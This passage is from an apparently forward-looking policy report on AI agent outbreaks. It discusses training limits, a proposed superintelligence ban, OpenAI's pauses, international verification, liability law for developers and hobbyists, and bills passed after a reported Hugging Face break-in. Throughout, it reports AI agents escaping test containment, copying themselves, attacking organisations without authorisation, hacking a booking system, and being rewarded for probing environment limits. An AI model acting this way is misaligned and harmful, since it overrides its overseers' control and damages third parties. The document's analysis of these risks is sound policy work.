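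Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to improve much on GPT-4's perplexity, it would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but hardly anything else until GPT-5.3. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit set today would probably bind sooner. The figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured them on a small amount of text.

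In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this effect using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Two years of progress would take nearly four years, or between about 2.7 and 5.7 years across the range. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, or to a world where companies can't improve their models by lowering perplexity. Companies in that world would presumably spend more on reinforcement learning, which would weaken the cap. But some open models may have improved by copying closed models whose pretraining was still advancing, and a cap on everybody would remove that help.

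The next drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, the score depends on how software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in four. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the software splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, although the model predicts the word just as well. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but companies also train on different data, so their scores would still be hard to compare. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same family.

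The last drawback matters most for outbreaks, because a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment. A perplexity limit could therefore produce models that know less but are more prone to breaking out, which might make an outbreak more likely.

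Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For outbreaks, it would make sense to add a test of self-replication. Most of these tests need a trained model, so by the time a model fails one, its weights exist and somebody can steal them. Loss is less informative, but researchers can use it to forecast a model's capability before the later stages of training. A sensible scheme would probably use loss, or total training operations including reinforcement learning, to decide when a developer must stop and test, and use the tests to decide whether it may continue.

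None of this is a rule yet. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves it.

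The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It would separately ban any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human experts. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that Brockman thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could cite his view in court as evidence that the ban covers Astra.

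The bill also covers "precursor" traits. The sponsors give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous abilities, but they have described the consequences in two ways. In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, a statement from Sanders' office lists systems with such abilities among those the law would ban. In the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of these abilities. Mythos 5 and several OpenAI models have attacked real organisations without permission, so the first version might make them illegal, while the second might only require their developers to retrain them.

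In November, the magazine Reason published an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Judging by the sponsors' summary, the title is probably right. Supporters could answer that some of today's models ought to be illegal, given how they have behaved. That is reasonable, but if Congress means to halt AI at or below its present level, it should do so openly. Otherwise a court will have to decide what counts as a broad range of tasks.

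Precursor traits are a more promising basis for preventing outbreaks than the general definition. Testers can measure whether a model can copy itself onto a defended machine or avoid a shutdown. Limits based on a short list of such abilities, each with a test and a threshold, would leave most uses of AI unrestricted. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens every other limit, though it would not target self-copying directly.

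### OpenAI's two pauses

A company can also pause training voluntarily, as OpenAI has done twice. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. After the September breakout, OpenAI took a broader pause, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to Constantin, OpenAI said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

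OpenAI then resumed frontier training under the stricter containment and monitoring described earlier. As far as its account shows, it did so because containment had improved, not because anyone had learned to train models that don't try to escape. The pause may have prevented another escape from the same training environment. But it lasted only 11 days, and researchers could presumably keep designing better algorithms during that time, so it can hardly have changed how capable OpenAI's models will be in 2027.

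Still, the episode shows that a leading developer can halt its most important work at short notice and restart without obvious disaster. In the first days of an outbreak, a government could ask every frontier developer to do the same for a few weeks. This wouldn't remove any of the 10,000 copies, but it would free staff and chips to help find them, and keep developers from training another model the same way before investigators knew what had gone wrong.

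The main weakness is the lack of a condition for restarting. The Sanders and Casar bill does include one, as its pause would end once the new agency had rules and a review process. But that could take years, or an administration under pressure could rush out weak rules in weeks. A condition tied to the danger would be better. For example, the developer could be required to explain why the agents began copying themselves and show that the next model does not.

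### A plan that begins with an emergency

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that leaders will do nothing substantial until AI is very advanced and has caused serious harm.

Governments would first deal with the emergency by tracing the rogue systems to the hardware they run on, for example through internet addresses, and slowing their spread by checking customers' identities and requiring proof that they are human. They might also run campaigns urging people not to help the agents. They could shut down systems confined to data centres fairly easily, but it may be impossible to shut down those that have spread across home computers.

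Governments would then monitor computing power worldwide and strictly limit how much anyone could use for training. They might shut chips off completely or allow approved work to continue, depending on how well inspectors could check what the chips were doing. If dangerous models already existed, the limits might also have to cover running and fine-tuning them. Governments would also ban some algorithmic research and restrict the release of the most capable models. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers, unless advanced models have already spread widely or training a dangerous one no longer takes much computing power.

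Their 2025 ratings of the necessary tools cover only whether the technology is ready. The levels are "high" (no technological obstacle), "medium" (significant work needed) and "low" (no working prototype).

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | high |
| Tracking chip shipments | high |
| Inspecting data centres | high |
| Verifiably closing chip factories | high |
| Capability thresholds | medium |
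| Security for model weights | medium |
| Defining and banning dangerous algorithmic research | medium |
| Monitoring through software | low |
| Monitoring built into chips | low |

Governments could use a compute threshold now, but it becomes less effective over time. Capability thresholds and research bans would make up for this, but they are less ready to use. Banning algorithmic research would also be far more intrusive than counting chips. It could mean tracking what leading researchers work on and monitoring their computers, because new ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

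Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Only dozens of highly advanced factories make them, and rival states could easily check that those factories were closed. But the halt would leave existing chips running, and each year of delay would mean more of them. After the McCandlish disclosure, it looks less likely that a chip shortage alone would prevent dangerous training for long.

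The order of events in "Last-minute Wake-up" is realistic, since governments often regulate after a disaster. But depending on an outbreak to start the process is risky. A minor outbreak might lead only to takedowns, and a severe one might leave too little time to set up inspections. The plan also needs a record of where the chips are, and Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because each year's shipments make it harder.

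### Checking on a rival

A limit agreed between the United States and China would require each to believe the other was obeying it. Inspectors can count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and watch for new factories, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text, so from outside, training looks much like answering customers. Inspectors would need some access to the work itself, which both governments would regard as a security risk.

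Supporters can reply that inspections need only make it likely that a government would discover a secret project before it got far ahead. If each quarterly inspection has a 30% chance of detecting a hidden run, a two-year project would escape all eight inspections about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), and few governments would bet on those odds. A five-month run would face only one or two inspections and would probably escape. Verification and erosion are therefore partly the same problem, because dangerous runs become easier to hide as they become shorter and smaller.

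Barnett and colleagues summarise an alternative strategy in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. This requires less trust, but states must still detect one another's projects, and a mistaken attack could start a war. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki favour an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body would face the same technical obstacles but could settle disputes about what inspectors had found.

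### Rivals at home and abroad

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products resembles a cartel, whatever its purpose. 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reports that Anthropic has discussed the pace of frontier development with OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Kaplan perhaps had this legal risk in mind when he described labs "individually" using Pachocki's measure.

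Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle to private agreements than to government limits, because companies that obey a law or a regulator's order are not conspiring. Congress could also protect narrow safety agreements. But a private pact could harm customers by becoming an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out, which is another reason to prefer a public limit with published terms. In an emergency, an order to every developer would also be quicker than negotiations between their lawyers.

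The most common objection to any limit is that others will not follow it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that AI's potential dangers do not justify a moratorium, especially since China is not slowing down. OpenAI has the same worry about companies and wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

The objection is strong when one country imposes a long limit. If the American lead is about six months, a one-year halt would leave the United States about six months behind. The most capable models would then come from developers in other countries, and an outbreak that began with one of those models would still reach American computers. If the lead is closer to two years, as the founders cited by Cheung and Wang believe, the United States could pause for several months to investigate an outbreak and remain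 ahead.

The objection is much weaker against a joint limit. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so its sponsors are not proposing that the country stop alone forever. China has its own reasons to consider a joint limit, because its borders would not stop self-copying agents either, and it has already shown some interest in reviewing frontier models before publication. An agreement might still prove impossible, but a rival's refusal to slow down now is poor evidence of what it would do after an outbreak had damaged its own banks, particularly if the United States offered to accept the same inspections.

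## Making developers pay for the harm

Under liability rules, developers could train whatever they liked, but they would have to compensate the people their models harmed. This would require no inspectors and no agreement between rivals, and in principle it would make developers more careful about every future model. But victims would be compensated only if they won their case and the developer was able to pay.

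### What a victim would have to prove

Claims like these fall mostly under tort law, which allows an injured person to sue someone they had no contract with. The rules below are broadly American.

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss. The dispute is usually about whether a sensible company would have taken a particular precaution that the defendant did not.

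Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. The victim must still prove that the activity caused the loss and that the loss came from what makes the activity dangerous.

To win a product liability claim against a company, the victim must show that a product it sold had a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect caused the harm. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new European directive, which applies from December 2026, will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

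American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. Much of the damage in an outbreak would come from scams and stolen computing time, so developers might not have to pay for it.

### A developer whose model escaped a test

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) that negligence by an AI company would be extremely hard to prove. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't accept "not building the model" as one.

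The Hugging Face case looks easier than Weil expected, because OpenAI has published much of the evidence. OpenAI could have run its monitors during the tests, or paused the run after the alert on 27 June. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) cites a research paper that OpenAI staff helped write in May. In that paper's tests of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the model's ordinary safety filters blocked every attempt at an exploit, but OpenAI left such filters off in July.

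OpenAI had a fair reason to turn off the model's filters, since testers need to see what a model can do without its safeguards. Its defenders compare this to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. But crash tests take place behind a barrier, and a negligence case would mostly be about whether OpenAI contained its test adequately.

A company is automatically liable for harm its employees cause while doing their jobs. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable, Weil wrote in an article quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

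Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI should fall under the same strict liability rule as explosives because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to agree if they see AI as socially useful. The rule also covers only uncommon activities. A developer would say that AI is common because more than a billion people use it, and a victim could reply that very few organisations train frontier models to hack. Product liability is the weakest route here, because OpenAI had not sold the model it was testing.

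None of this has helped Hugging Face, which decided not to sue for now. A strong legal claim puts no pressure on a developer if the victim would rather stay on good terms with the developer than sue.

### Publishers of open weights and hobbyists

Several people usually make decisions about a model after it is published and before it does harm. One might strip out the safeguards, another might build an agent on the model, and a third might give that agent a credit card. The publisher can argue that these people caused the harm. A victim would have a stronger case with evidence that the publisher knew the model tended to copy itself, or never tested for it. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a university that gave a model away would probably not be liable under it.

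Strict liability for publishers would be much more powerful, but a common objection is that it would curtail open-source AI. Kahn (2026) lists this among the possible drawbacks in *Strict liability is gaining traction*. Whether it is a drawback depends on how dangerous the models are, because the rule is meant to discourage the release of a model that can copy itself onto well-defended machines.

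Negligence claims against hobbyists will often be strong. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Asking whether its owner should have limited what it could do requires no knowledge of neural networks.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal from July 2026, would go further and treat whoever deploys a model as if they had done everything it did. If the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, also want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They argue, for example, that a business that replaces its writers with AI should still be responsible for the errors.

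These rules make sense for companies, but most hobbyists couldn't pay. If a hobbyist with $100,000 in savings started an outbreak that did $143 million of damage (the earlier figure for 46 days of unchecked doubling), the savings would cover less than 0.1% of it.

| Defendant | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose model escaped a test | strong if staff missed clear warnings | possible, but courts may refuse | weak, because nothing was sold |
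| Publisher of open weights | hard, because other people chose how to use the model | probably needs a new law | uncertain, especially for free or modified models |
| Hobbyist who lost control | often strong, but little money to collect | still little money to collect | weak, unless the hobbyist sold the agent |

### When agents have copied and changed themselves

The table assumes that the victim knows whom to sue. Suppose one of the 10,000 copies in the invented outbreak tricks a retired teacher out of $5,000. The teacher has to find out which copy did it and where it came from, and then show that they would not have lost the money if the defendant had behaved properly.

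The 8,000 copies that call commercial models leave records with the model providers, so investigators might manage the first two steps. A copy that runs open weights leaves no such records. Even if police recover its files, they may find that it has rewritten its instructions several times since a hobbyist launched the original, and has replaced its hosted model with a downloaded one. The hobbyist, the developer of the hosted model and the publisher of the downloaded one could each blame the other two, or say that the agent's own changes caused the loss. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues that courts must answer "Which AI Did It?" before they can hold anyone accountable, and that this is unusually hard when agents copy, split and merge.

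Courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how a machine works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, which itself suggests that the car was defective. This kind of inference helps to prove a defect, but a rogue copy has no number plate to trace it by. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep records of their actions, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains. Such records would help with agents that went wrong recently, but not much with copies that had deleted them.

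A court could also divide the damages among developers without identifying which copy of a model caused the harm. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California let people harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because many companies had made the drug and nobody could tell whose pills a particular patient had taken. Under a similar rule, a developer whose model ran 60% of a rogue population might pay 60% of the damages. The rule would be harder to apply to rogue agents, because they differ in what they can do, whereas DES was the same whoever made it. Each developer's share would also change every week.

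Lopez (2026) agrees in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that liability can reach companies like OpenAI, but says it doesn't cover agents with no owner and proposes a credit system for AI instead. An agent without an owner still runs on a model that somebody trained, so a rule aimed at developers could narrow this gap if investigators could identify the model.

### The incentive and its ceiling

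Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on better containment and spare other people $5 million of expected damage. If it never has to pay for the damage, it saves money by doing nothing. Liability for the damage gives it a reason to act before the model exists, when it can still change the training, delay the release or cancel the project. The regulator doesn't need to know which precaution is best, because the developer has a financial reason to find out. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore disagrees with three other scholars who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

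Making developers pay for the harm treats the cause, since it would apply to models nobody has designed yet. It has little effect on an outbreak under way, because the rogue copies face no penalty in court.

The incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

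A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so the most it expects to pay is:

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The developer therefore expects to pay $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. If the release would earn $3 billion, the developer expects to come out $2.5 billion ahead, even though the expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion. Strict liability doesn't change this, because it makes the developer more likely to lose the case but no more able to pay. Making several companies jointly responsible helps a little, but Weil estimates that it would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten. If a disaster destroyed the courts, nobody would have to pay anything.

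A developer also doesn't pay for the harm that follows when its progress leads rivals to hurry and take less care. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that the developer could not sensibly be held liable for that harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes to get around the ceiling by making developers pay earlier. When a model causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the risk of that catastrophe.

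In the example, the developer escapes responsibility for $950 billion of the possible harm, which is an expected $9.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the model causes a near miss instead, with only minor damage. To make up the shortfall, the punitive award would have to be:

$9.5 billion ÷ 0.2 = $47.5 billion

The developer could just about pay that. If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the award would have to be $190 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Its expected payments for near misses and catastrophes together would then be at most $3 billion of the $10 billion. With these numbers, the scheme works fully only if the chance of a near miss is at least 19%.

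Weil accepts this limitation, replying to a reader that the framework "wouldn't work very well" if companies expected warning shots to be rare. The events of 2026 are somewhat encouraging, since OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Small accidents seem to come before large ones, at least with present models.

The legal obstacles are bigger. Courts can currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. If a near miss cost its victims $10 million, an award of nine times that would be $90 million, about a five-hundredth of what the formula requires. Weil thinks legislatures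 are more likely than courts to make the change, but a statute would face the same constitutional challenge.

Juries would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. A jury that put the chance at 1% would award 100 times as much as one that put it at 0.01%, and experts' estimates differ by at least that much.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. OpenAI could rule out a second intrusion at Hugging Face by blocking that one website, which would do nothing to prevent an outbreak. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. This is the right principle, but a court could apply it only with a good theory of how outbreaks start.

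### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure themselves before they train or deploy an advanced model. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. According to Voss, Weil proposed in July 2026 starting the duty when a company begins using a model internally, because the Hugging Face break-in involved no product launch.

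A $100 billion insurance policy would raise the expected payment in the example from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, which is still only 15% of the harm. The greater benefit of insurance is that somebody more cautious than the developer would judge the risk. An executive who thinks the danger is imaginary won't be deterred by the thought of a lawsuit, but would still have to pay a premium set by an insurer who disagrees.

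The insurer has to know what to charge, though, and nobody has records of outbreaks like the records house insurers have of millions of fires. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI's unpredictable failures strain the ideas of foreseeability and causation that insurers depend on. Some insurers are already protecting themselves, and since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

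If no insurer would sell a policy, a compulsory insurance rule would amount to a ban on training. Some supporters would say that a developer unable to convince any insurer should not go ahead. But insurers may refuse because they lack data, not because they have found a danger, and the rule would then block safe models as well as dangerous ones.

American nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and in return the law caps their total liability. A similar fund for AI could compensate the retired teacher without anyone having to trace the copy. But a cap would bring back the problem Weil wants to solve, because developers would not be liable for harm above it.

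### Stricter liability for autonomous, general and capable systems

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a more selective rule in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Everyone responsible for such a system would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Ordinary negligence law would normally still apply to a system that was weak in one of the three respects, such as a program that excels at predicting how proteins fold but does nothing else.

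This would steer developers towards safer designs without banning anything, and it would spare Saxton's household lights. It also fits the danger well, because an agent needs some of each of the three qualities to keep itself running on the open internet.

The boundaries of the strict rule are hard to draw, however. A developer could sell a capable, general model that only answers questions, and a hobbyist could make it autonomous in an afternoon with OpenClaw. Exempting the developer would leave many likely outbreaks outside the rule, but holding it liable would bring in nearly every general model. Kahn mentions that strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do their work itself. Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns, although the threat of prison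 could influence an executive whose company is already risking everything.

### Lawsuits and investigations since July

American states acted first. In early August, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve its records of the break-in, and that it stop the tests that had led to the break-in until the company could show that it can run them safely (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*).

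On 24 August, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena for documents and data. The legal basis is the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These laws mostly concern what companies tell their customers, so they would be more useful against a company that promised careful testing and didn't deliver it than against one that had promised nothing.

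On 29 September, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed in California what seems to be the first civil suit over the break-in. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-crime law and relies on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted alone. The group had to show an injury of its own, so it cited the dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing people about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants no damages, only court orders, including one against "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation. The word "knowingly" could weaken the case, since OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after it had happened. The group alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face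 hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's own suit followed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has.

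The size of the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size, if the court counts each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counts each of a million misled users.

Florida sued OpenAI in June and has since asked the court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, also list inquiries by Montana, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission. They object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers' decisions, which could give the company a defence. Their objection is right for court cases, since carelessness can be the very reason an agent is outside anyone's control. Investigators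 should look for the person who was careless.

Criminal charges look unlikely. American hacking law requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any. Calo told AFP, in a report published by eNCA, that a company or individual would have to be at least reckless. Voss recalls that when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty. Some people want tougher laws. In *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, says that only consequences as serious as prison would work. The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but it could also make engineers afraid to report a near miss.

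Civil suits carry a similar risk of discouraging disclosure. The non-profit's complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own technical report, so the next company's lawyers may advise it to publish less. A legislature could reduce this risk by lowering penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and raising them for those that conceal incidents.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

Federal law has changed little. In August, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main AI-specific law that Congress had passed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. It might settle the argument over whether software counts as a product, but it would help less with a model that nobody had sold.

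Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The act has little to do with rogue agents. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation could have mattered much more, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025. Supporters argued that differing state liability rules would burden small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the moratorium risked leaving a regulatory vacuum. Fifty sets of rules would be a nuisance, but Congress could fix that by replacing them with a national rule.

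### Rules that developers know in advance

Liability can influence a decision only if the person making it expects to pay. A verdict in 2028 may compensate the victims of a break-in in 2026, but it comes too late to change how OpenAI set up the test. The prospect of a verdict has some influence, but developers will discount it according to how likely they think it is. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court will hold it liable, it will treat $100 million of harm as $25 million.

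Courts can't easily remove this doubt. Weil notes that they can't credibly announce their policies in advance, because they decide cases only as they arise. A few early cases would reduce the doubt, and Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that an agent has broken out. But if models improve quickly, developers may train several generations of them before the first appeal is over. A legislature can state the rule beforehand, including who pays, whether carelessness matters and how much insurance a developer needs.

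A liability law passed during an outbreak would come too late to prevent it, but developers would know about the law before they trained their next models. Lawmakers might instead be tempted to shield the company that trained the agents' model from lawsuits, because officials would need its help and its lawyers might ask for protection in return. Protecting the company's emergency work would do little harm. But if the protection also covered the decisions that led to the outbreak, other developers would learn to expect a similar deal with the government after a large enough disaster.

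## Preparing before the crisis so that better measures are chosen

In the first weeks of an outbreak, lawmakers might write a sensible liability rule, or they might shield the developer from liability. Their choice will depend heavily on what someone has already drafted, because few people can write a good AI law in a week.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of sudden policy change, which describes three mostly independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, which may go years without a sponsor. Politics shifts as elections, lobbying and the public mood change what officials can do. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. Windows are short and hard to predict, so people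 who already have a proposal and know the officials have an advantage.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could prepare for an AI crisis, gives three American examples of existing proposals shaping laws passed in response to a crisis. In 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, working largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. In the third example, a commission on cyber security published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020. A law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on those recommendations but did not pass until 2022.

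In all three cases the winning proposals came from inside government, so they are weaker evidence of what outside advocates can do. The cases were also chosen afterwards because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the drafts that were ready for a crisis but were never adopted.

### Which measures have a head start

An emergency favours some ready proposals over others, though Kingdon's account doesn't predict which will win. Officials need results within days, so they will prefer measures that use existing powers and give them something to show. Police can photograph seized servers, but a limit on training succeeds by preventing a later outbreak, which can't be photographed.

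Officials also meet less resistance when a measure burdens people who can't organise. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* describes the AI industry's advantage over safety advocates, citing more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. Someone running OpenClaw on a spare laptop has little such lobbying power, and a foreign company has no domestic voters behind it. By this reasoning, a frightened government would start with takedowns, then try banning agents or licensing hobbyists, and only later restrict the developers of frontier models.

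### Reactions from July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 provides a partial test, since the Hugging Face break-in alarmed people without doing much damage. The first bill came on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's admission. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, adds that the bill would make review by the National Security Agency mandatory, with penalties. Such a bill takes more than a day to draft, so Warner's staff must have started before 21 July.

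The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. Its sponsors also cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models, so work on it may have begun before July too. Five advocacy leaders had supporting statements ready when the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced the bill. In the same week or soon after, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits by outside auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, as *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* reported. This was apparently the FRONTIER Act. Two of its six sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already published a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, by mid-June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

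Reactions abroad took longer. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning tighter rules after the breach of its Medicare portal. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web, it promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

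| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Kind of measure | Drafted before the admission? | Binding by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Secure AI Development Act | testing and incident reports | almost certainly | no |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | emergency shutdown | probably in part | no |
| late July | FRONTIER Act | outside audits | probably in part | no |
| 3 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | limit on training | unclear | no |
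| September | Senator Kennedy's bill | shutdown capability | unclear | no, the Senate blocked it |
| September | Stop Rogue AI Act | standards for finding agents | unclear | no |
| November | Australia's plans | tighter rules | unlikely | no |
| 9 November | Paris Call | testing and shared alerts | unclear | no, voluntary |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's call | global framework | no text yet | no |

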